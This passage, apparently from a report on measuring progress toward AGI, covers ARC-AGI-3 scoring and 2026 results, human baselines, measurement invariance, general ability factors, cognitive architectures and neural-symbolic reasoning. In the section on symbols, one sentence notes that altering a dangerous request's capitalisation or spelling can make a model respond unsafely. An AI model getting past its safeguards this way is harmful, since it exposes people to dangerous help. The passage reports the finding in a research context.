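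### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 more narrowly measures how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out both and plan how to win.

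The designers tried to rule out help from education or culture. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers do assume that players understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as bouncing, and the idea that some things act on purpose. Players learn the controls in the first level of each game and combine what they have learned in later levels. Pressing buttons at random should almost never win a level after the first. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and keeps 110 hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition.

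The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. If h is the human number for a level and a is the system's, the level score, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives it, is

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If people need 12 actions and the system takes 18, it scores (12/18)², or 0.44. Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit instead of half. The equation in the paper squares the maximum as well, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text also gives 1.15.

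Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the game score is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k)/(1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ)/(1 + 2 + … + n)]

Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, scores 0.44 on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.44)/15, or about 52 percent. The first term in the formula limits the game score to 10/15, or 67 percent, however quickly the system finished the four levels. The final result is the average of the scores for all the games.

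This formula counts only moves in the game as actions, not thinking. A system can reason for as long as its developer is willing to pay for, while a person who sits and thinks uses up time in the testing session. The paper uses action counts as a stand-in for data, time, computing and risk together, and acknowledges that this choice is opinionated.

### The people behind the human baseline

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it paid participants about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved, and they saw each game only once. About ten people usually tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level.

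This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100 percent of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. Across the 25 public games, players found complete solutions in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

The baseline also leaves out people who got stuck. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle player as the baseline, or the slower of the middle two. In the game sp80, only two of the 12 players finished the last level, so the baseline there is the slower of those two. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard nobody else could reach. Even with the more lenient rule, a system that scores 100 percent is considerably better at these games than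 most of the people ARC Prize tested.

### Results from March to December 2026

Leading models failed almost completely at first. In March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10. A system would score about half a percent if it finished only the opening level, at a person's pace, in a handful of the 55 games. The next models did no better than Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 at 0.18, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. At the end of June the best official score was still 1.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.8, according to Karten's *Continual Harness*.

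Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent on July 24. In early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. It scored 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter" that also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

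By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapter. Faisal reports that it scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one. Smaller systems did well too. Tufa Labs scored 72.56 percent to win the ARC-AGI-3 competition, in which programs run without internet access. Nobody won the competition's $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open model, that reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card. It learned each game by keeping notes in files, without training on the games it was playing.

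It's not entirely clear which harness's result should be compared with human results. ARC Prize originally decided not to allow harnesses on its official leaderboard because a future AGI wouldn't need special help with a new task. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. For these games the second approach seems fairer, because human players can remember the reasoning behind their last move when they make the next one. An adapter that works for any long task also isn't special help with ARC-AGI-3.

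AI's advantage doesn't extend to cost. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while a participant who played several games in a session cost ARC Prize less than half that. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra is that efficient in its use of actions, on one kind of task.

When ARC Prize released its human data, it called them the "receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. A very low score did support that claim, because a system that can't learn a simple game can't learn everything people can. A perfect score would be much weaker evidence that AGI had arrived, since a system might learn these games and still be unable to learn a trade. ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas. The organisation says the gap it measures keeps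 changing, so each of its tests has to become easy for AI before the next one appears.

### Measurement invariance

All three schemes rely on an assumption from human testing, that a good result on a task indicates the same ability in a machine as in a person. Psychologists call the required property measurement invariance. A test has it for two groups if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

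P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A mathematics test with long word problems may lack this property for native speakers and recent immigrants. Two students who are equally good at mathematics can get different scores because one reads the language slowly.

To check for invariance, psychologists often model each test score as

score = τ + λθ + error

where θ is the person's ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on it and τ is the average score of someone with θ = 0. They check whether the same abilities explain the results in both groups, then whether each test has the same λ, and then whether it has the same τ. Comparing the average ability of two groups properly requires all three.

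The human equation can give absurd answers for a machine. Suppose people recall seven digits on average, and each standard deviation of working memory adds 1.5 digits (an invented figure). Someone who recalls ten digits is two standard deviations above average. On the same scale, Centaur's recall of 256 digits would be 166 standard deviations above average. A language model has the digits in front of it as text, so its score reflects how much text it can process and barely measures the working memory that limits people.

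Personality tests show a clear failure of invariance when given to language models. In *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023), Florian Dorner, Tom Sühr and colleagues gave models questionnaires that describe the same trait in opposite ways. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their answers also didn't separate into the five personality factors that psychologists find in people. Personality isn't intelligence, but the study shows that a well-tested human questionnaire can fail to measure what it was designed to measure when a language model answers it.

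ARC-AGI-3 raises similar doubts. Its designers wanted to test reasoning while keeping perception easy. A person sees a coloured picture, but a model may receive 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs scores on the test. If so, a low score that would indicate poor planning in a person could instead reflect poor perception in a model. ARC Prize has some evidence against this explanation. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent when researchers gave it a harness with hand-written strategies, so it could evidently perceive the grid. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

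People and AI models can also score highly for different reasons. A game that is new to every human participant may resemble thousands that a developer has generated to train a model. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this had already happened with the two earlier ARC tests. When ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as plain numbers, the model's reasoning used the colour that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

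The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 far less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data specific to the genre, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Settling the matter would take more unfamiliar games from people with no connection to ARC Prize.

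### A general factor in AI

Even if a test measures the same thing in people and machines, it may not predict the same things about them. Employers can use a short reasoning test to choose among applicants because people who reason well also tend to learn a job quickly. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open since the 1970s.

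Across models, however, abilities do correlate, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić applied factor analysis to the results of 1,232 language models on a public leaderboard and 88 on an older one. A single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation, compared with somewhat under half in a typical set of human tests. Model size correlated with this factor at 0.49.

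Other analyses found more than a single general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, a 2023 study that Burnell led before the DeepMind framework, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors fitted the results better than one, and the researchers interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac chose 12 tests to match abilities in CHC theory and analysed the scores of 591 models. They again found a general factor, but knowledge merged with reading and writing into one group. They suggested that the general factor might be better described as achievement than as intelligence, because models may have learned the material directly in training.

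Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are also strongly correlated, with large exceptions. For the 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both tests in ARC Prize's results table, the rank correlation is about 0.89. But Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.46 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 and 7.78 percent. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 and 2.55 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 and 72.44 percent. Differences between harnesses probably explain part of this spread.

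A general factor among models is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks. If psychologists tested toddlers and adults together, nearly every ability would correlate strongly with every other, because adults are better at almost everything. A leaderboard similarly mixes small, old models with large, new ones. Many entries are also variants of a few base models, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

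Developers' priorities could produce the same pattern. A company with more money can buy more computing power, better data and more training in every subject that customers value or benchmarks test. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI raised this possibility in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), after finding one main dimension in models' scores and a smaller one on which Anthropic's models stood out. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a compatible claim about jagged profiles, that models do well in subjects where they have enough knowledge and training can use exact feedback on their answers. If so, a model is good at both mathematics and programming because developers trained it hard in both, and its success is little evidence of how well it would do in a subject without such training.

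Factor analysis can't detect an ability that doesn't vary among those tested, and this is a more serious problem with AI models than with people. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. If every model on a leaderboard did the same, the scores on that test wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with scores on any other test. Researchers could then find a very strong general factor across models that all lacked an ability nearly every adult has.

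## Does current AI have the components of a human cognitive architecture?

Factor analysis can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, but a list of the parts of a human mind might. Cognitive scientists have drawn up such lists for decades and turned several into working programs. With a good list, one could check which parts a current AI agent has, which parts its harness imitates and which are missing.

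### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a list that they called a standard model of the mind. It describes what several programs they had helped to build, all simulating the fixed machinery of a mind, have in common. Lebiere worked on ACT-R, which psychologists use to predict how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make. Laird and Rosenbloom worked on Soar, which has controlled robots and simulated pilots, and Rosenbloom later developed Sigma. The list is now called the Common Model of Cognition, the name that AAAI (2018), a society of AI researchers, used for a follow-up symposium.

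A human cognitive architecture has five parts. Perception brings in information, and a motor system carries out actions. Working memory holds what the mind is currently dealing with. Declarative memory stores facts and events, and procedural memory stores skills as rules, each with a condition and an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates such a rule with a simple example from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a thermostat that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off.

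The parts interact in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, the mind compares its rules with the contents of working memory and chooses one action. To add 3 and 4, it might use one cycle to start retrieving the sum from declarative memory. The answer, 7, then enters working memory, and another cycle starts the movements for saying it. The mind can compare many rules at once, but it makes at most about 20 choices a second, so a long train of thought takes many cycles.

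ACT-R also has an equation for how easily a fact comes to mind:

B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

Each t is the number of seconds since one of the person's uses of the fact. A fact used 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago has a B of ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. A fact used once, nearly three hours ago, has a B of about −4.6. ACT-R retrieves the first fact much faster and may fail to retrieve the second.

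Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom thought the agreement among architectures was a sign that researchers were getting the mind's structure right. But the architectures aren't independent. Newell created Soar with Laird and Rosenbloom, and ACT-R uses the kind of rules that Newell had brought into psychology. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question whether such agreement is good evidence, and also argue that the standard model has a glaring omission.

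### Testing the model on brain recordings

Andrea Stocco and colleagues looked for independent evidence in fMRI recordings from the Human Connectome Project, which scanned healthy young adults as they did various tasks. They matched each part of the Common Model to a region of the brain, for example working memory to the prefrontal cortex and procedural memory to the basal ganglia, and tested whether the regions influenced one another as the model predicts. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, explain the method, which uses the equation

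dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the five regions and x is outside events, such as a picture appearing on a screen. C gives the effects of those events on each region, and A gives the strengths of the connections between regions. A proposed architecture determines which connections in A can exist. For instance, if all signals have to pass through the prefrontal cortex, the direct connection from long-term memory to action must be zero. The researchers fitted each architecture to the recordings and compared the results, penalizing complexity.

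The Common Model fitted the data better than its rivals across tasks including language, mathematics, decision-making and judging social situations. Sibert and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 168 people resting in the scanner. The Common Model again beat six alternatives, with a 96.4 percent probability of being the architecture that best fits the most people. Connection strengths at rest correlated with those during tasks at 0.83 on average, almost the same as the correlation between different tasks.

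*Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) calls the Common Model "validated by large-scale neuroscience data", which seems too strong. The experiments ranked seven ways of connecting the same five regions, so they couldn't have shown that the mind has a sixth part. One rival also had the prefrontal cortex as a hub and differed from the Common Model only in lacking a direct link between perception and action. *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data* provides some support. It started from the recordings instead of a diagram, looked for regions whose past activity helps predict activity elsewhere, and found a network that shares many connections with the Common Model.

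The Common Model covers only human-like minds, according to *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*, an earlier test on four tasks, so even a perfect fit would be evidence only about such minds. An AI system that lacks one of the model's parts isn't organised like a person, but it might still be an AGI.

### The parts of a language-model agent

Older architectures lost popularity in AI because they needed people to write many rules in advance and to describe the world in logical terms. Sumers and colleagues think language models can solve both problems. A rule in a traditional architecture turns one set of symbols into another. A language model similarly turns a prompt into the prompt plus a continuation, but it has learned from text how probable each continuation is. They put a language model at the centre of an architecture like Soar's and call the framework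 CoALA.

In a CoALA agent, the harness first collects the goal, recent observations and any relevant notes into a prompt. The model proposes one or more actions, and the model or the harness's code evaluates them. The harness carries out the chosen action, such as running a program, saving a note or moving a robot, and adds the result to working memory for the next cycle. The agent Reflexion, for example, could save the note "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" after a failed attempt and read it before trying again. Another agent, Voyager, learned to play Minecraft and saved each new skill as code.

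Applied to the agents of late 2026, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Part of a human architecture | Nearest equivalent in an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The text in the context window | Present during a call; the harness carries it to the next one |
| General knowledge | The model's weights | Present |
| Memory for new facts and events | Saved notes and searchable documents | Imitated by the harness |
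| Existing skills | The weights and the agent's code | Present |
| New skills | Saved instructions and programs | Imitated by the harness |
| Perception | Text, image and sound inputs | Present in many models |
| Action | Tools and robot controls | Supplied by the harness |
| Decision cycle | Repeated calls to the model | Supplied by the harness |
| Gradual improvement with practice | Changes to the weights during use | Usually missing |

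The harness has so much to do because a language model keeps no information from one call to the next, as Sumers and colleagues point out. Some of what the harness supplies closely resembles parts of psychological models. An agent called Generative Agents chose which memories to retrieve by how recent, important and relevant they were, and recency is also the main factor in ACT-R's equation.

Other matches are looser. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, which is faster than the Common Model's 50-millisecond cycle. But if one cycle is a whole call that produces 500 tokens, it takes ten seconds, or 200 times as long as the human cycle. The agent's design doesn't determine which comparison is right. A context window that holds several novels is also a loose match for human working memory, in which people struggle to hold a long telephone number.

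*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) points out that an agent can have a component without using it well. For example, an agent with an excellent store of notes may still fail to notice that a new fact contradicts an old one. Upreti and colleagues also think agents generally lack a layer that monitors a whole task and intervenes when it is going badly. They cite tests of 16 models, which often failed to apply what they knew about their own abilities to new situations. But the Common Model has no separate part for this kind of monitoring either, and its creators have suggested that the existing parts can handle it.

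### A change of memory in ARC-AGI-3

Developers rarely publish the results of removing one component from an agent and leaving the rest unchanged. ARC-AGI-3 provided something close to that experiment in July 2026. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly and found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

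OpenAI ran the 25 public games again with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the average human tester. The model also produced only a sixth as many tokens. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. In its guide for developers, OpenAI attributes the improvement to the settings alone, with no changes to the model.

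OpenAI published only the combined result, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the original harness removed something that GPT-5.6 had learned to rely on. A model trained without that reasoning might have gained less. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that it might be unfair for companies to use different settings, but that this was acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

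ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra on hidden games support OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the provider adapter, which also compacts long histories, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting. So memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from how the adapter handled long histories.

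### Memory supplied by a harness

Whether such memory belongs to the AI system depends partly on what one means by "system". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the model from the tools, retrieval and external memory in the products people use, and attributes several common errors to confusing them. For example, GPT-6 Astra's weights store nothing about a game it has just played, but the product OpenAI sells keeps a record of the game at least until the conversation ends.

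Philosophers have argued over a similar case. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook and looks up the address of a museum when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it. An agent's notes can meet these conditions better than Otto's notebook, since the harness can include the notes in the model's input at every step.

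Hendrycks and colleagues describe large context windows and search tools as "capability contortions" that make up for missing abilities and can give a false impression of generality. But if a harness works unchanged on unfamiliar tasks, it seems fair to count its memory as part of the system. If a person has to redesign the harness for each new task, its memory shouldn't count, because the person is doing some of the adapting.

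The settings in OpenAI's experiment helped a model keep track of a single game, which is closer to extending working memory than to supplying long-term storage, on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero. Notes can hold only what someone can put into words or code. An experienced mechanic can hear that a bearing is about to fail, but a new mechanic who read a description of the sound would still need practice. An agent that learns only by writing notes may have the same difficulty with such skills, however many notes it keeps. Adding a training step to the harness to update the model's weights would help, provided that the new training didn't damage old skills.

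### Specialised parts inside the model

The diagram of an agent shows the language model as one box, but training can produce specialised parts inside it. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for these parts by adapting a method neuroscientists use to find the human language network, which compares a person's brain activity during real sentences with the activity during strings of made-up words. They gave both kinds of text to 18 language models and picked out the units whose activity differed most.

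They then switched these units off. The models became drastically worse at language tasks, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did much less harm. This is stronger evidence than a brain score alone, because it shows that the models need these units for language tasks. The language units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. The researchers also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people, and found them in some models but not in others.

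These specialised units resemble regions of the brain more than they resemble parts of the Common Model. They specialise in language, whereas working memory and procedural memory are defined by what they do with information on any subject. A model could therefore have a well-defined language network and still have no place to store new memories. Models with quite similar abilities also seem to be organised differently, which casts doubt on the idea that general ability requires a particular set of specialised parts.

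### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture of six deliberately designed modules in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, using built-in drives and a trained estimate of later costs. An actor searches for the best actions, a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

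If s is the state, a is an action, f is the world model and C is the cost, the actor looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where each new state is f(previous state, a)

A robot holding a full cup of coffee could predict that a fast turn would spill it, rate that outcome as bad, and turn slowly, without having to spill any first. LeCun wants the world model to predict an abstract description of what happens next instead of every pixel. A person crossing a road has to predict where the cars will be, but not how each leaf on the trees will move.

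Meta built some of this design into V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan simple movements for robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. It had perception, a world model and a way to search for good actions, but its cost function measured only the difference between a predicted state and a picture of the goal, and it had no configurator. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to develop world models.

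A separate world model may be unnecessary for some tasks. *Unified Mind Model* (2025) describes LeCun's architecture as an alternative but proposes using a language model as the world model. Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3. In its notes, it described the games' objects and rules in a compact notation of its own, which it used to plan. When ARC Prize let it run code during a maze game, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. These games have exact rules and a small grid, so the result doesn't tell us much about physical tasks such as a robot making coffee. But it does show that an agent can perform the function of LeCun's world model without having a separate module for it.

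### The Newell Test

Psychologists have tried to judge theories of the mind with a checklist. Newell thought his colleagues spent too much time on narrow questions, and in 1980 and 1990 he listed what an architecture for the human mind would have to achieve. In 2003, John Anderson, who created ACT-R, and Lebiere condensed these lists into the 12 criteria of the Newell Test. The first nine concern what the mind does: behave flexibly, respond in real time, adapt, use vast knowledge, cope with a changing world, combine different kinds of knowledge, use language, be self-aware and learn. The last three require an architecture that develops as a child does, could have evolved and could be implemented by a brain.

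Anderson and Lebiere applied the test to ACT-R and to the neural networks of the 1980s. ACT-R got its best grade for responding in real time and the networks got theirs for fitting the brain, while both got their worst for evolution. Each theory received the same mix of grades (one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst"), so the grades show each theory's relative strengths and weaknesses but not which theory was closer to explaining the mind.

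The test could easily be adapted for AGI by dropping the requirements that apply only to living things. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) sets aside the last three criteria in this way when it compares the list with its own definition of intelligence. It also finds that Newell's list leaves out whether anything truly matters to the system and whether the system can work with others, so an agent could meet every criterion and still be useless in a team.

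In *Poppering the Newell Test*, Taatgen (2004) objects that the test rewards a theory for covering many areas but doesn't do enough to rule out false predictions. For example, *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on the model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, reports that the model won the equivalent of 16 "cognitive decathlons" of ten experiments each. Yet the model can recall far more digits than any person. This is a serious fault in a theory of the human mind, but an AGI may have a superhuman memory, so Taatgen's objection matters less if the aim is to measure ability.

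Soar is a stronger counterexample to measuring progress by counting components. By the early 2010s it had working memory, procedural memory, separate memories for facts and events, perception, action and several forms of learning. It could even write new rules for itself while running, whereas most language models can't update their weights during use. Yet GPT-4 could do a far wider range of tasks without a harness. Most of the gain came from how much GPT-4 had learned and how well it could use that knowledge, which counting components doesn't measure.

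de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose recording both a system's workflow and the way it organises knowledge. In one of their examples, a doctor observes, decides, treats and evaluates in the same order for years. During that time the doctor may discover that one supposed disease is really two, and later find a rule that covers both. A second doctor could follow the same steps and never revise a diagnosis. Their mathematics is meant to make such differences between AGI designs precise, but it doesn't yet measure how capable a design is.

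A checklist is more useful for working out why an agent fails. Upreti and colleagues would score each component by disturbing it during a task. To test memory, they would plant a fact that contradicts later information, or extend the session beyond the context window. To test planning, they would make a tool return different kinds of errors and see whether the agent changed its plan or just tried again. They haven't yet run the experiment, but they expect agents with the same overall success rate to have different weaknesses and therefore fail at different jobs.

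## What does the ability to reason with symbols show?

Soar and other older architectures used symbols and rules that people wrote. A language model works with long lists of numbers, and many cognitive scientists used to think that no such system could reason generally unless its designers built symbols into it. AI systems now write programs, prove theorems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. How much this shows about AGI depends on where the symbols come from, because a notation that a system devises for a new problem is a stronger sign of general ability than a symbolic engine that designers added for one subject.

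### Variables, rules and compositionality

A symbol is a discrete mark that stands for something, like a word or the x in an equation. Suppose a child learns a game in which "clap twice" means clapping two times and "hop twice" means hopping two times. The child could memorise the two commands separately, or could learn a rule that covers both:

X twice → X X

Here X is a variable, a placeholder that any action can fill. If the child then learns that "dax" means touching one's nose, the rule gives the meaning of "dax twice", although the child has never heard the phrase. The child can also work out "dax twice and clap" from the meanings of the words and how they are combined. Linguists call this property compositionality, and it greatly reduces how much the child has to learn. A child who has learned only 12 words (ten actions, "twice" and "and") can carry out 20 short commands, with each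 action done once or twice, and 400 longer ones that join two short commands.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why people can reason with symbols. They started from the fact that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", which they called systematicity. People who know a language don't learn such sentences separately, as a tourist might from a phrasebook. A symbolic system is systematic automatically. The two sentences contain the same three symbols in different positions, so a system that can build one can build the other.

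In the networks of the 1980s, by contrast, each thought could be a separate unit. A designer could easily build a network that could represent dogs chasing cats but not cats chasing dogs. Some networks might happen to represent both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory to explain why people always can. They accepted that the brain might be a network whose neurons carry out symbolic operations. In that case, they argued, the symbols would explain how people think, and the neurons would matter only as hardware.

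This makes it hard to refute the argument by building a better network. If the network isn't systematic, it is a poor model of the mind, and if it is, Fodor and Pylyshyn can say it is really a symbol system. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that critics mostly replied either that specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that people were less systematic than they claimed. Neither reply settled what an ordinary network would learn from examples.

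### SCAN and meta-learning

Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument with an experiment. Their SCAN data set, published in 2018, has about 20,000 commands such as "jump twice and walk", each paired with the actions it calls for. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, on a random 80 percent of the commands. The networks did almost perfectly on the rest.

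The networks did far worse when the test required them to apply a rule. In one version, they were trained on "jump" only by itself, but on the other verbs in every kind of command. The best network then got 1.2 percent of commands such as "jump twice" right. In another version, the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, and the best score was 20.8 percent. The networks had succeeded on the random split because they had seen very similar commands in training.

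Other researchers soon got networks to pass parts of SCAN by adding symbolic machinery or by generating extra training examples with the verbs swapped. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google used a general language model instead. They showed it 14 examples and prompted it to break each long command into shorter ones before answering. It got 99.7 percent of the long commands right, compared with 16 percent when it only reasoned step by step. The test no longer separated neural networks from people, but Zhou and colleagues had given the model the idea of breaking commands into parts.

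In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni tried to train this ability directly. They first taught people a small invented language in which some words meant coloured circles and others meant operations, such as repeating something three times. People followed the rules on about 81 percent of new instructions. Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of such languages. The words changed meaning with each language, so memorising them was useless, and the network had to get better at working out meanings from a few examples and combining them. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

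The transformer followed the rules of new languages about 82 percent of the time. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating words from left to right when an operation should have changed their order. The same method brought its errors on the "jump" test below 1 percent. But the transformer got every item wrong on the SCAN test with longer sequences, so it had learned to combine words in new ways but not to handle longer sequences.

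This weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because an ordinary network became systematic through practice. Symbols may still be important, since Lake and Baroni used symbolic rules to generate the languages it practiced on. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, make a similar point about large language models, which learn from sentences and computer code that people produced using grammar and logic. In terms of Marr's levels, they think symbols describe the problem that people and networks have to solve, while the algorithm both use may only approximate symbolic reasoning.

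Language models produce new combinations. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. They also acknowledge failures. For example, changing the capitalisation or spelling of a dangerous request can make a model respond unsafely. People aren't perfectly systematic either. Both people and language models judge an argument's logic less accurately when they already have an opinion about its conclusion.

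### Kautz's types of neurosymbolic system

Researchers who want to combine networks with symbols have tried many designs. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types in a 2020 lecture that he published in 2022:

| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and produces symbols | A language model |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, whose search program asks networks to evaluate positions |
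| A network passes its results to a symbolic program | A network identifies the objects in a picture and a program answers questions about them |
| Symbolic rules generate a network's training examples | A network learns integration from problems that a program created |
| Designers build rules into a network's structure | A network whose connections represent logical formulas |
| A network calls a symbolic reasoner as part of its own thinking | A language model that runs code comes close |

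Every language model is neurosymbolic under the loosest of these types, because text consists of symbols. The label is therefore little help in judging whether a system needed a special design, and it is more useful to ask who supplied the symbols.

### AlphaGeometry and Lean

AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues published in January 2024, shows what a symbolic engine can add to a language model when designers build the two into one system. The engine starts with the facts in a geometry problem and applies rules of geometry and algebra until it finds nothing new. If it hasn't proved the required statement, the language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine tries again with the extra facts.

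Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that its angles at B and C are equal. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, because AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and the triangles share AD. The triangles are therefore identical in shape and size, so the angles at B and C are equal. Choosing D takes something like intuition, because one could add endless other points, while the rest of the proof follows from fixed rules.

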